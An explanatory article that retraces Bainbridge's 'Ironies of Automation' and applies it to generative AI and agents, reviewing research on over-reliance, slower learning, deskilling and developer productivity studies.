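# Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" applied to generative AI and knowledge work

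## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

The ironies of automation are the ways automating a job can produce the opposite of what its planners expected. The phrase comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper in the engineering journal *Automatica*. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can leave its human operator with a harder and more important job than before, while taking away the practice that made the operator good at it.

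Researchers on human error and machine design have cited the paper ever since it appeared. Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016. Mica Endsley has since applied its argument to artificial intelligence in general, and Auste Simkute and colleagues then applied it to generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. AI agents carry out many steps of a task by themselves, using tools. The usual proposal for keeping them safe is to have a person oversee them, and the EU's AI Act makes effective human oversight one of its main safeguards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses Bainbridge's argument to explain why oversight may fail, since long use of such systems wears down the abilities that an overseer needs.

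### The operator who stays

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where operators sit in a control room and keep quantities such as temperature and pressure at target values, though some of her examples come from aircraft flight decks. She had spent years studying people who did this kind of work, including operators who controlled the electricity supply to steel-making furnaces. She was writing a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators named operator error as a cause, and, as Strauch recounts, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether.

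Bainbridge argued that automation does not remove human operators. She cited K. S. Bibby and colleagues, who had observed in 1975 that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. This observation is the basis for the irony that opens her paper: the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". In her paper, the expectation is often the designer's.

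Bainbridge argued that a designer may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble when the plant is running. She had no figures on this, and people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because they were hard to interpret. The operator also still has to do whatever the designer could not think how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them.

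### Taking over from the machine

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

Bainbridge points to studies of operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another by hand. Experienced operators did it smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of how hard to push a control and when. An operator who once ran the plant well but has since only watched a computer run it may therefore have become a beginner again. Such an operator has to act, wait and see what happens, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Fixing those corrections adds to the work. Operators need to take over only when something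 has gone wrong, and they are likely to lack the above-average skill and lighter workload they should have at that moment.

Later writers use "deskilling" to mean losing a skill because a machine now does the work. Bainbridge used the word mainly to describe a job that has been reduced to monitoring, with the loss of status this brings.

Strauch applies Bainbridge's account of manual take-over to an accident on a cruise ship with 4,454 people on board. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong settings for the sea they were in into the automatic navigation system, and had then left the bridge. When the ship began to turn more and more sharply, the second mate switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the swings larger, until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. The accident closely resembles Bainbridge's account, including the oscillation,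 but lack of recent practice may not have been the cause. The mate did not know what settings his superiors had entered, and that alone could have led even a practised helmsman to fail.

Finding out what has gone wrong takes cognitive skill. An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault has to devise a new strategy based on their beliefs about how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people who mostly monitor machines have trouble with this as well. How efficiently people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory depends on how often they use it, and she asks readers to recall a school subject in which they once passed an examination and which they have not thought about since. This kind of knowledge also develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Classroom theory is a poor substitute because trainees who learn it without practical exercises have no task to attach it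 to, so they will probably not understand much of it, and they will not remember much of it either.

The people who monitored automated systems in 1983 had earlier run such processes by hand. Bainbridge reports "some concern" that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A former manual operator may forget these skills, but if knowledge develops only through use, an operator who starts after automation never learns them. This is a different problem from deskilling and harder to fix, because a refresher course assumes earlier training. A plant's good record under its original crew is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once that crew has retired. Bainbridge gives no data on this, and could hardly have had any, because the later generations had not yet started work.

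Besides skill and knowledge, the operator needs to know what the process is doing at this moment. Bainbridge called this working storage, and stressed that it includes the predictions and decisions the operator has already made about where the process is heading and what to do next, as well as readings from dials. It takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer at once does not have that time, and must decide on minimal information.

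Researchers now study this as situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor who no longer follows the work closely enough to step in well is out of the loop. The National Academies attribute this to lapses of vigilance, misjudged trust, poor feedback from the automation, and the lower engagement of people who have less to do. An experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch describes, is consistent with this. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

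### Watching the machine

Bainbridge thought that operators whose only job is to watch, and to call the supervisor if something looks wrong, face even worse difficulties. Vigilance studies, for which she cites Mackworth (1950), had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Unlikely faults therefore require an automatic alarm with a sound, but someone must then notice if the alarm stops working, and operators do not closely monitor a system that has behaved well for a long time. One classic way to force their attention was to make them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

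Calling the supervisor may not help either, because the supervisor is out of practice too. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. According to Strauch, the operators thought the alarms meant a break in the flow inside an intact pipe. They kept to that diagnosis for more than 17 hours and started the pumps twice, which drove more oil out of the rupture. The supervisors they called in agreed with them. More than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled.

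Bainbridge also warned, in general terms, that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until it is too late to correct. Strauch describes a flight that fits this warning. A Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep, spiralling dive. The pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the water. Strauch chose accidents that illustrate Bainbridge's paper, so they show that the mechanisms she described occur, but not how often.

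Bainbridge called it a more serious irony that operators must monitor a computer that was installed because it can do the job better than they can. In some processes the right values change from minute to minute, and operators need special training or displays to know what correct behaviour looks like. Where engineers can specify the decisions fully, the computer makes them faster than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions seem acceptable. She described this as "an impossible task", because if the computer is used where human judgement is inadequate, the operator has no sound basis for judging its decisions.

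Better training or more alert operators would not answer this objection, which is more about logic than psychology. It assumes that checking a decision means, in effect, making it again at the computer's speed. Checking is difficult but possible for someone who can test a result without repeating the work behind it, or who can spend all afternoon on the check.

"Ironies of Automation" includes a short section on morale. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. She thought a "very boring but very responsible" job was one of the worst types because it gives people no chance to develop or maintain the qualities the responsibility requires.

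### What she proposed

To maintain operators' manual skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that idea is laughable, she wrote, then the plant must provide practice on a simulator. She argued that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one, whatever it costs. Later studies cited by the National Academies give some support to hands-on practice, finding that periods of manual control during automated work improved people's engagement and helped them retain skill.

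Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to focus on general strategies and on solving problems with the information at hand. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and she found it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions when they are kept on for their intelligence.

To help the person monitoring an automatic system, Bainbridge recommended alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", though she warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse people. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way. She was wary of displays that require too little thought. People remember information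 better when they have had to process its meaning, so operators may learn little about the plant from a display they can take in without effort.

Bainbridge accepted that computer assistance can help, and the experiments she reviewed had mixed results. In one, performance got worse with computer aid because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In a third, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when the conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Computer assistance seems to help when the workload is high.

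Operators get plenty of practice in a normal day when alarms are frequent, but little when the system rarely needs them to step in. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony.

### The conditions she assumed

Bainbridge recommended that a system shut itself down automatically when something fails, provided that shutting down is simple and cheap. Processes that cannot simply be stopped, such as an aircraft in flight, are harder because somebody has to stabilise them. What an operator can contribute then depends on how fast the failure unfolds. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. If the failure unfolds within seconds, as it may in some nuclear reactors, no person can respond adequately and the plant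 needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Some failures fall between these extremes and leave just enough time for responses that operators have practised until they are second nature.

In her conclusion, Bainbridge wrote that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", but that they become less effective when time is short. Most of the research that followed also studied work done under time pressure. IEEE Spectrum's *Are We Automating Ourselves Into a Corner* describes some thirty years of work centred on fields where human safety comes first and there is little time to recover from a problem, beginning with aircraft. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?*, extended the argument to financial trading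 and cloud computing, where a failure can also spread quickly.

Some of the problems Bainbridge describes are much less serious without time pressure. An operator who can halt the process and study it for an hour can work out its current state and check a decision made too fast to follow. Other problems remain, because an hour is not enough to recover a skill that has faded over years or to gain knowledge that comes only from running the process oneself.

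## How did Endsley and Simkute apply the argument to AI?

In 2023, forty years after Bainbridge's paper, Mica Endsley published *Ironies of artificial intelligence* in the journal *Ergonomics*. She treats AI as an advanced form of automation, so the problems Bainbridge described, such as fading skills, apply to it too. She argues that AI adds five ironies of its own. Auste Simkute and colleagues then asked more narrowly why people who use generative AI at work sometimes get less done.

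### The automation conundrum

Endsley builds on the automation conundrum, which she formulated in 2017 from about thirty years of research. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. A system has more automation if the machine handles more functions, runs for longer, works at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of tasks. By this measure, an AI agent that works alone for an hour is more automated than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

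Part of the reason is that people stop watching a reliable system closely, as Bainbridge had already argued. Endsley cites a review that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. A list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots noticed the problem in time, so it cannot show how much reliability weakens oversight.

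Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can still do less harm overall. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and its overseer catches 90 of them. A better system makes 10, but the overseer pays less attention and catches 5. The share of errors that get through rises from a tenth to a half, but the number falls from 10 to 5. The better system does more harm only if the errors that get through are much more harmful. That may sometimes happen. Endsley cites Chris Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can lead to more catastrophic outcomes in unusual situations.

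### Endsley's five ironies

Endsley's first irony is that artificial intelligence "is still not that intelligent". Writing a few months after ChatGPT's release, she argued that it could only rephrase information in its underlying data and predict which words were likely to come next, and that it made things up. She also argued that machine learning copes badly with new situations, partly because it lacks a model of cause and effect. She concluded that AI would not take over jobs completely and that people would have to make up for its shortcomings.

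Her account of what AI cannot do is now out of date. Since then, AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest and contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite both results in *Humanity's First Exam*, but they study how the same kind of model can fail at tasks most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

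They tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but models also fail on text problems. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded school-level maths problems, and the median model got at least one rewording wrong for 18% of the problems it had solved in their original wording.

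Endsley's conclusion that people must make up for AI's shortcomings therefore still holds for work in which errors matter, but the reason has changed. She thought AI needed human help because it was not intelligent enough. It now needs checking because it is very capable and its failures are hard to predict. If a colleague can solve a research problem in mathematics, we can safely assume they can count mugs, but we can't assume this of an AI model.

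Endsley's next irony is that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less able people are to understand it. People direct their attention using a mental model, a working idea of how a system behaves and where it fails. A system that has learned from data has no distinct rules for people to inspect, and even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it relies on. Users therefore have to build their mental model from experience, and they often get it wrong. If the system changes, their mental model goes out of date without their noticing. Endsley was describing systems that keep learning during use. Most language models do not, but their providers replace them often, which has much the same effect on users.

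She also argues that more capable AI weakens people's habit of compensating for a system's weaknesses. People who realise they do not know what is going on normally act cautiously and look for more information, but people are bad at noticing when their situation awareness is poor. Endsley's analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how much people knew about a situation and how much they thought they knew. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both may be right, because a driver with Autopilot has more time to look around but may also stop paying attention. Endsley's explanation is that awareness becomes more variable, and drivers cannot tell when it is low.

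Another irony concerns bias, which Endsley defines broadly enough to include any use of a system outside the conditions it was trained for. Staff usually cannot see these biases, even though their organisation may expect them to correct for them. The AI's recommendation also anchors their judgement, because people tend to start from it and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second person who works the problem out alone.

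The last of the five is that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it. People judge information by its source, its age, how it was produced and whether other evidence conflicts with it. A chatbot can merge many sources into one confident answer that hides all of this, and the answer may be only partly right. Endsley cites a test from January 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That figure describes an early model, but the difficulty depends more on how answers are presented than on how often they are wrong. A chatbot that links to its sources restores some of the information people need to judge its answers.

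The last four ironies can arise even when AI is capable. As AI improves, people find it harder to understand and easier to stop compensating for its shortcomings. Anchoring and fluent language mislead people whenever the AI's answer is wrong. All four ironies would be harmless if AI never made a mistake that mattered, so their harm depends on the uneven reliability that Kelly and colleagues measured.

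### Four causes of lost productivity

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, compared user studies of generative AI with decades of research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automated systems. The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2024 and later in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*. They accept that generative AI raises productivity in some studies, and give four reasons why it may fail to do so in others. Much of their evidence comes from programmers using GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as they typed.

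Simkute and colleagues call the move from making something to judging what AI has made the production-to-evaluation shift. When airlines introduced automatic detection of nearby aircraft, pilots' workload moved to supervising the new system rather than falling, and pilots reported that trying to understand it took time away from flying. In an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, programmers using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. Checking whether the generated code was correct had become the bottleneck. Programmers in several studies said that errors were harder to find in code they had not written, because they had no intuition about where to look. Simkute and colleagues point out that the shift is only partial, since writing a good prompt is also production.

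Generative AI can also restructure work in unhelpful ways, by adding tasks, changing their order and removing information people relied on. Automation in paper mills moved operators into control rooms, away from the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Similarly, programmers who got code from Copilot instead of a question-and-answer site lost the discussions in which other programmers compare and explain solutions. In a study by Barke and colleagues, programmers wrote detailed comments only to give Copilot more context, then spent time deleting them. Long suggestions also drew them into writing code before they had designed the program. Bainbridge had likewise warned that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves.

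Interruptions are the third cause. Here Simkute and colleagues rely on general research into attention rather than a case from a cockpit or a plant. People take longer to resume a task after a long or complex interruption, and cope better with one that comes at a natural break. Barke and colleagues found that long suggestions from Copilot were most disruptive when programmers already knew what they wanted to write. One programmer with five years' experience in the language stopped to see whether Copilot had suggested something better. Experienced programmers learned to dismiss such suggestions, but by the time they dismissed one, they had already lost their train of thought.

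The last cause is that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Bainbridge wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. An autopilot relieves pilots in straight flight, when they have little to do, but they may have to reprogram it during landing, when they are already busy. Copilot was good at small, repetitive pieces of code, and in the experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues it led to more failures on medium and hard tasks. The most successful users in Barke's study broke a problem into very small tasks for Copilot, but Copilot could not help them break it down, which was the demanding part. Making tedious tasks easier can also lead people to do more of them, as happened in *Configuration Work* (2025) to people who had hoped that a language model would free them for creative work.

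The paper is a synthesis with no experiment of its own. It collects cases in which generative AI caused difficulty, so it can explain how people lose time but not how often. Its evidence also comes largely from code completion, but programmers increasingly use agents, which can plan a task, edit many files and run tests before anybody looks at the result.

The shift from production to evaluation still happens with agents and is probably larger, because an agent produces more for a person to judge. RISE, a Swedish research institute, describes the scarce resource as the speed at which a human can understand, evaluate and redirect the system's output. The restructuring of workflows also continues, since an agent takes over all the steps through which a programmer would have come to know the code.

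Agents change the problem of interruptions more. An agent working in the background does not interrupt a programmer's typing, but it may stop to ask for a decision, and a person who runs several agents has to keep switching between them. Adomaitis, who writes for RISE, reports that one person there can have seven agent terminals open at once and that this is no longer unusual. The evidence about hard tasks is the most outdated. Agents can divide up a large problem themselves, so AI no longer helps only with the small pieces. People still have to decide what they want and judge whether a large, unfamiliar result provides it, which may be the hardest part of the job.

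### A worked example

An invented example shows how the time spent on review can cancel out the time saved on production. A programming task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the programmer spends 5 minutes writing the prompt and 20 reviewing the code. There is a 30% chance that the code is unusable and the programmer has to do the whole task by hand. If the code is unfamiliar, the review takes 40 minutes.

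| Expected minutes | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewing the result | 20 | 40 |
| Redoing the task (30% of 60) | 18 | 18 |
| Total with AI | 43 | 63 |
| Total by hand | 60 | 60 |

AI saves 17 minutes on average in the first case and adds 3 in the second. The two methods take the same time when the review takes 37 minutes. Individual times vary widely around the average. With familiar code, the programmer usually finishes in 25 minutes but needs 85 when the attempt fails.

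If a better model cuts the risk of failure from 30% to 5%, the expected total falls to 48 minutes even with the 40-minute review, so AI saves time again. But the review finds nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. A programmer who instead glances at the code for five minutes, and misses every failure, finishes in 10 minutes and passes on bad code one time in 20. This is how the automation conundrum affects the programmer, because a careful review looks more like wasted time as the AI becomes more reliable.

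The example leaves out some points in favour of AI. Code written by hand also contains errors and needs review, and asking the AI to try again may take much less than an hour. But the example also favours AI by assuming that a full review catches every failure.

### How far does knowledge work resemble a process plant?

Bainbridge worried most about processes that fail fast and are hard to shut down. Most knowledge work is far more forgiving and lacks most of that time pressure. A draft contract does not change while a lawyer reads it, so the lawyer can take a break, reread a clause, ask a colleague or go back to an earlier version. A programmer can run tests before anybody uses the code.

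However, nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent, or easily recover a payment. The volume of work can also bring back time pressure, since a person who has to review the work of seven agents may have to hurry through all of it. Simkute and colleagues cite a study of stock traders who switched from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders could not follow the trades in real time, so they monitored them at a more general level and missed more of what was happening.

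In one respect, knowledge work is harder to supervise than an industrial plant. When a physical process goes wrong, it usually moves a dial or sets off an alarm eventually. But a wrong clause in a contract can read as smoothly as a correct one and may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. Extra time helps only if the reader uses it to look for a fault, and the text may give no sign of one.

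As with Bainbridge's operators, extra time does not restore a skill that has faded. But if people use the time to read carefully, they can gain some of the understanding they would have gained by doing the work. The worked example includes an additional 20 minutes for this reading.

Knowledge workers are better off than Bainbridge's operators in two ways. Many can choose to do some tasks by hand, and a person who corrects AI drafts all day is exercising judgement, while an operator may watch steady dials for weeks. The second advantage shrinks as the drafts improve. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on agents in office work, argues that Bainbridge's point about vigilance then applies, since an overseer looking for errors sees very little happen.

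Other researchers have extended the analogy to particular occupations, so far with limited evidence. McCabe, Björkman and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Programming Automation*, ran a small pilot study of novice programmers and drew parallels with Bainbridge's paper. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed 1,575 Reddit comments and more than 120 articles by user interface designers. Most of the designers were optimistic, though one complained that AI doesn't save time if its output has to be verified. Shukla and colleagues accept that design differs from monitoring an industrial process, but argue that designers who delegate sketching and early ideas to AI may get less practice in the thinking behind their craft. Their evidence is what designers wrote about AI, and they did not test anyone's skills.

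## Do people who work with AI lose skill or think less critically?

Claims that AI makes people worse at their work often conflate four outcomes: how fast people work with AI, how much effort they put into checking its output, whether they fail to learn a new skill while using it, and whether they lose a skill they already had. For example, a programmer may finish sooner with AI but learn nothing, or work more slowly without losing any skill.

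The two problems Bainbridge foresaw, skills lost and skills never learned, need different evidence. To show deskilling, researchers must test people without the AI before and after a period of use, and ideally compare them with similar people who did not use it. To show that AI stops people from learning a skill, they can take people who do not have it yet, let half learn with AI, and test everyone without it. Such an experiment can take an hour, whereas a skill may take months or years to fade, so the evidence about learning is much better than the evidence about loss.

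### Speed with the AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up developers' work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They could use AI on some tasks, chosen at random. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

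Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. This fits the shift from production to evaluation that Simkute and colleagues described. But reviewing and cleaning up the output took only 9% of their time, so it cannot explain the whole slowdown. The developers also lost more time on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, conjecture that such differences explain much of the disagreement between productivity studies, but none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this.

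The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR has had trouble measuring their effect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones. In the raw results (METR, 2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

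METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance does not show that the developers had lost any skill, because people can prefer working with AI and still be able to work without it.

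In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated working three times as fast with AI as without it. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt estimates this large, and its own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. In the newest study, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows that better models make people faster, but the pilot did not include work without AI.

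*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

### Effort spent checking

A survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University is the usual source for the claim that AI users think less critically. They asked 319 knowledge workers for three examples each of using generative AI at work, and collected more than 900. Al-Sibai (2025) reports in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* that workers who trusted the AI's accuracy said they had thought less critically, while those who trusted it less said they had thought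 more. Lee and colleagues also restate Bainbridge's argument that people who handle only the exceptions miss routine practice, "leaving them atrophied and unprepared when the exceptions do arise".

The survey did not test that argument, and the headline of Al-Sibai's article goes beyond what the survey found. Lee and colleagues asked about critical thinking only once and did not measure anyone's ability, so they could not observe a decline. The correlation may not mean that trust reduces thinking, because people may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought with or without it. Self-reports are also a poor guide to what people do. The developers in METR's first trial did not know whether AI had made them faster or slower, and critical thinking is harder to notice than how long a task takes.

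An experiment with 758 management consultants, described in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), gives better evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants who used it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. The researchers also chose one complex business problem that was beyond GPT-4's abilities, and consultants with AI were 19% less likely to solve it correctly than those without.

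This is evidence of over-reliance, because consultants who worked without AI solved the problem more often than those who used it. It does not show that AI users had lost any knowledge. It also does not show how often over-reliance happens, since the researchers picked the problem because the AI would fail at it. Newer models may solve that problem, but they still make mistakes that their users do not expect.

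*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises other studies in which people relied too heavily on AI. Recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving, as one would expect from Endsley's automation conundrum. In another set of experiments, participants barely examined the AI's suggestions before accepting them, and said they felt more confident even after it had made mistakes. Experience may not prevent over-reliance. Incorrect AI advice led both novice physicians and experienced radiologists to misdiagnose more often than they did without advice.

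### Skill never acquired

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Over half had been coding for seven years or more. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with the library. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

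Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did this work, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as some accounts say. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

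The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median participant ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Several of the common errors involved ideas the quiz tested.

Results also varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

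| How participants used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
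| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as the group without AI. Retyping the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it but did not noticeably improve quiz scores. These groups were tiny, though, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the library and might have scored well whatever they did.

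The experiment measured what people knew immediately after a short task with a library they had no reason to remember, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents require less human participation, but they did not test this.

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The data do not record who used AI, so Yao inferred it from users' practice: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to roughly 6% of the average gain.

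However, Yao found no statistically significant link between the pattern and slower improvement among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among those qualifiers who had joined Codeforces in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though this result was borderline (p = 0.055). Yao interprets these results to mean that programmers who qualify use AI to support their practice, while many others use it to replace practice.

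That is plausible, but the same pattern could come from someone who has started choosing easier problems. The shift towards this pattern also did not closely coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The study therefore shows that AI-like practice is associated with different results in different groups, but not that AI caused them.

Learning also depends on whether beginners get suitable work. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight people about to enter software engineering in South Korea and six senior engineers. They concluded that senior engineers now use AI for small bug fixes and routine coding that they once gave to juniors. If so, even juniors who are willing to work without AI may have no tasks to learn from. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said they learned less deeply with AI than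 through reading, research, and trial and error. They also asked senior colleagues fewer questions about how to write code, though they still asked about project conventions and design decisions. These findings are based on interviewees' impressions of their own learning and work, and neither study tested their skills.

### Skill lost

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by researchers in Poland of specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The specialists began using an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, in live images, but it was available only on some days. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed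 without AI, a relative fall of about a fifth.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have changed, such as which patients the specialists examined without it. The fall may also reflect attention more than skill. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the specialists might recover quickly once they know they have to work alone, whereas a faded skill would need practice. The specialists were also spotting growths in images, which is very different from writing or programming with a language model.

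Lenharo's article also cites software engineers as people whose abilities AI degrades, but its evidence is Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Those engineers had never used the library, so they had no skill with it to lose. Yao's data on programmers cover several years, but they also show slower improvement and no loss of existing skill.

In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported on accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Once they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is the kind of deskilling Bainbridge predicted in industrial plants, but it took many years and the system did not use AI.

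The other study, by Autor and colleagues (2026), gave practising patent lawyers AI for three months and then set them a task without it. Yao reports that senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI helped some junior lawyers learn and replaced learning for others. The senior lawyers' result is the opposite of deskilling, although three months may be too short for a skill built over many years to fade.

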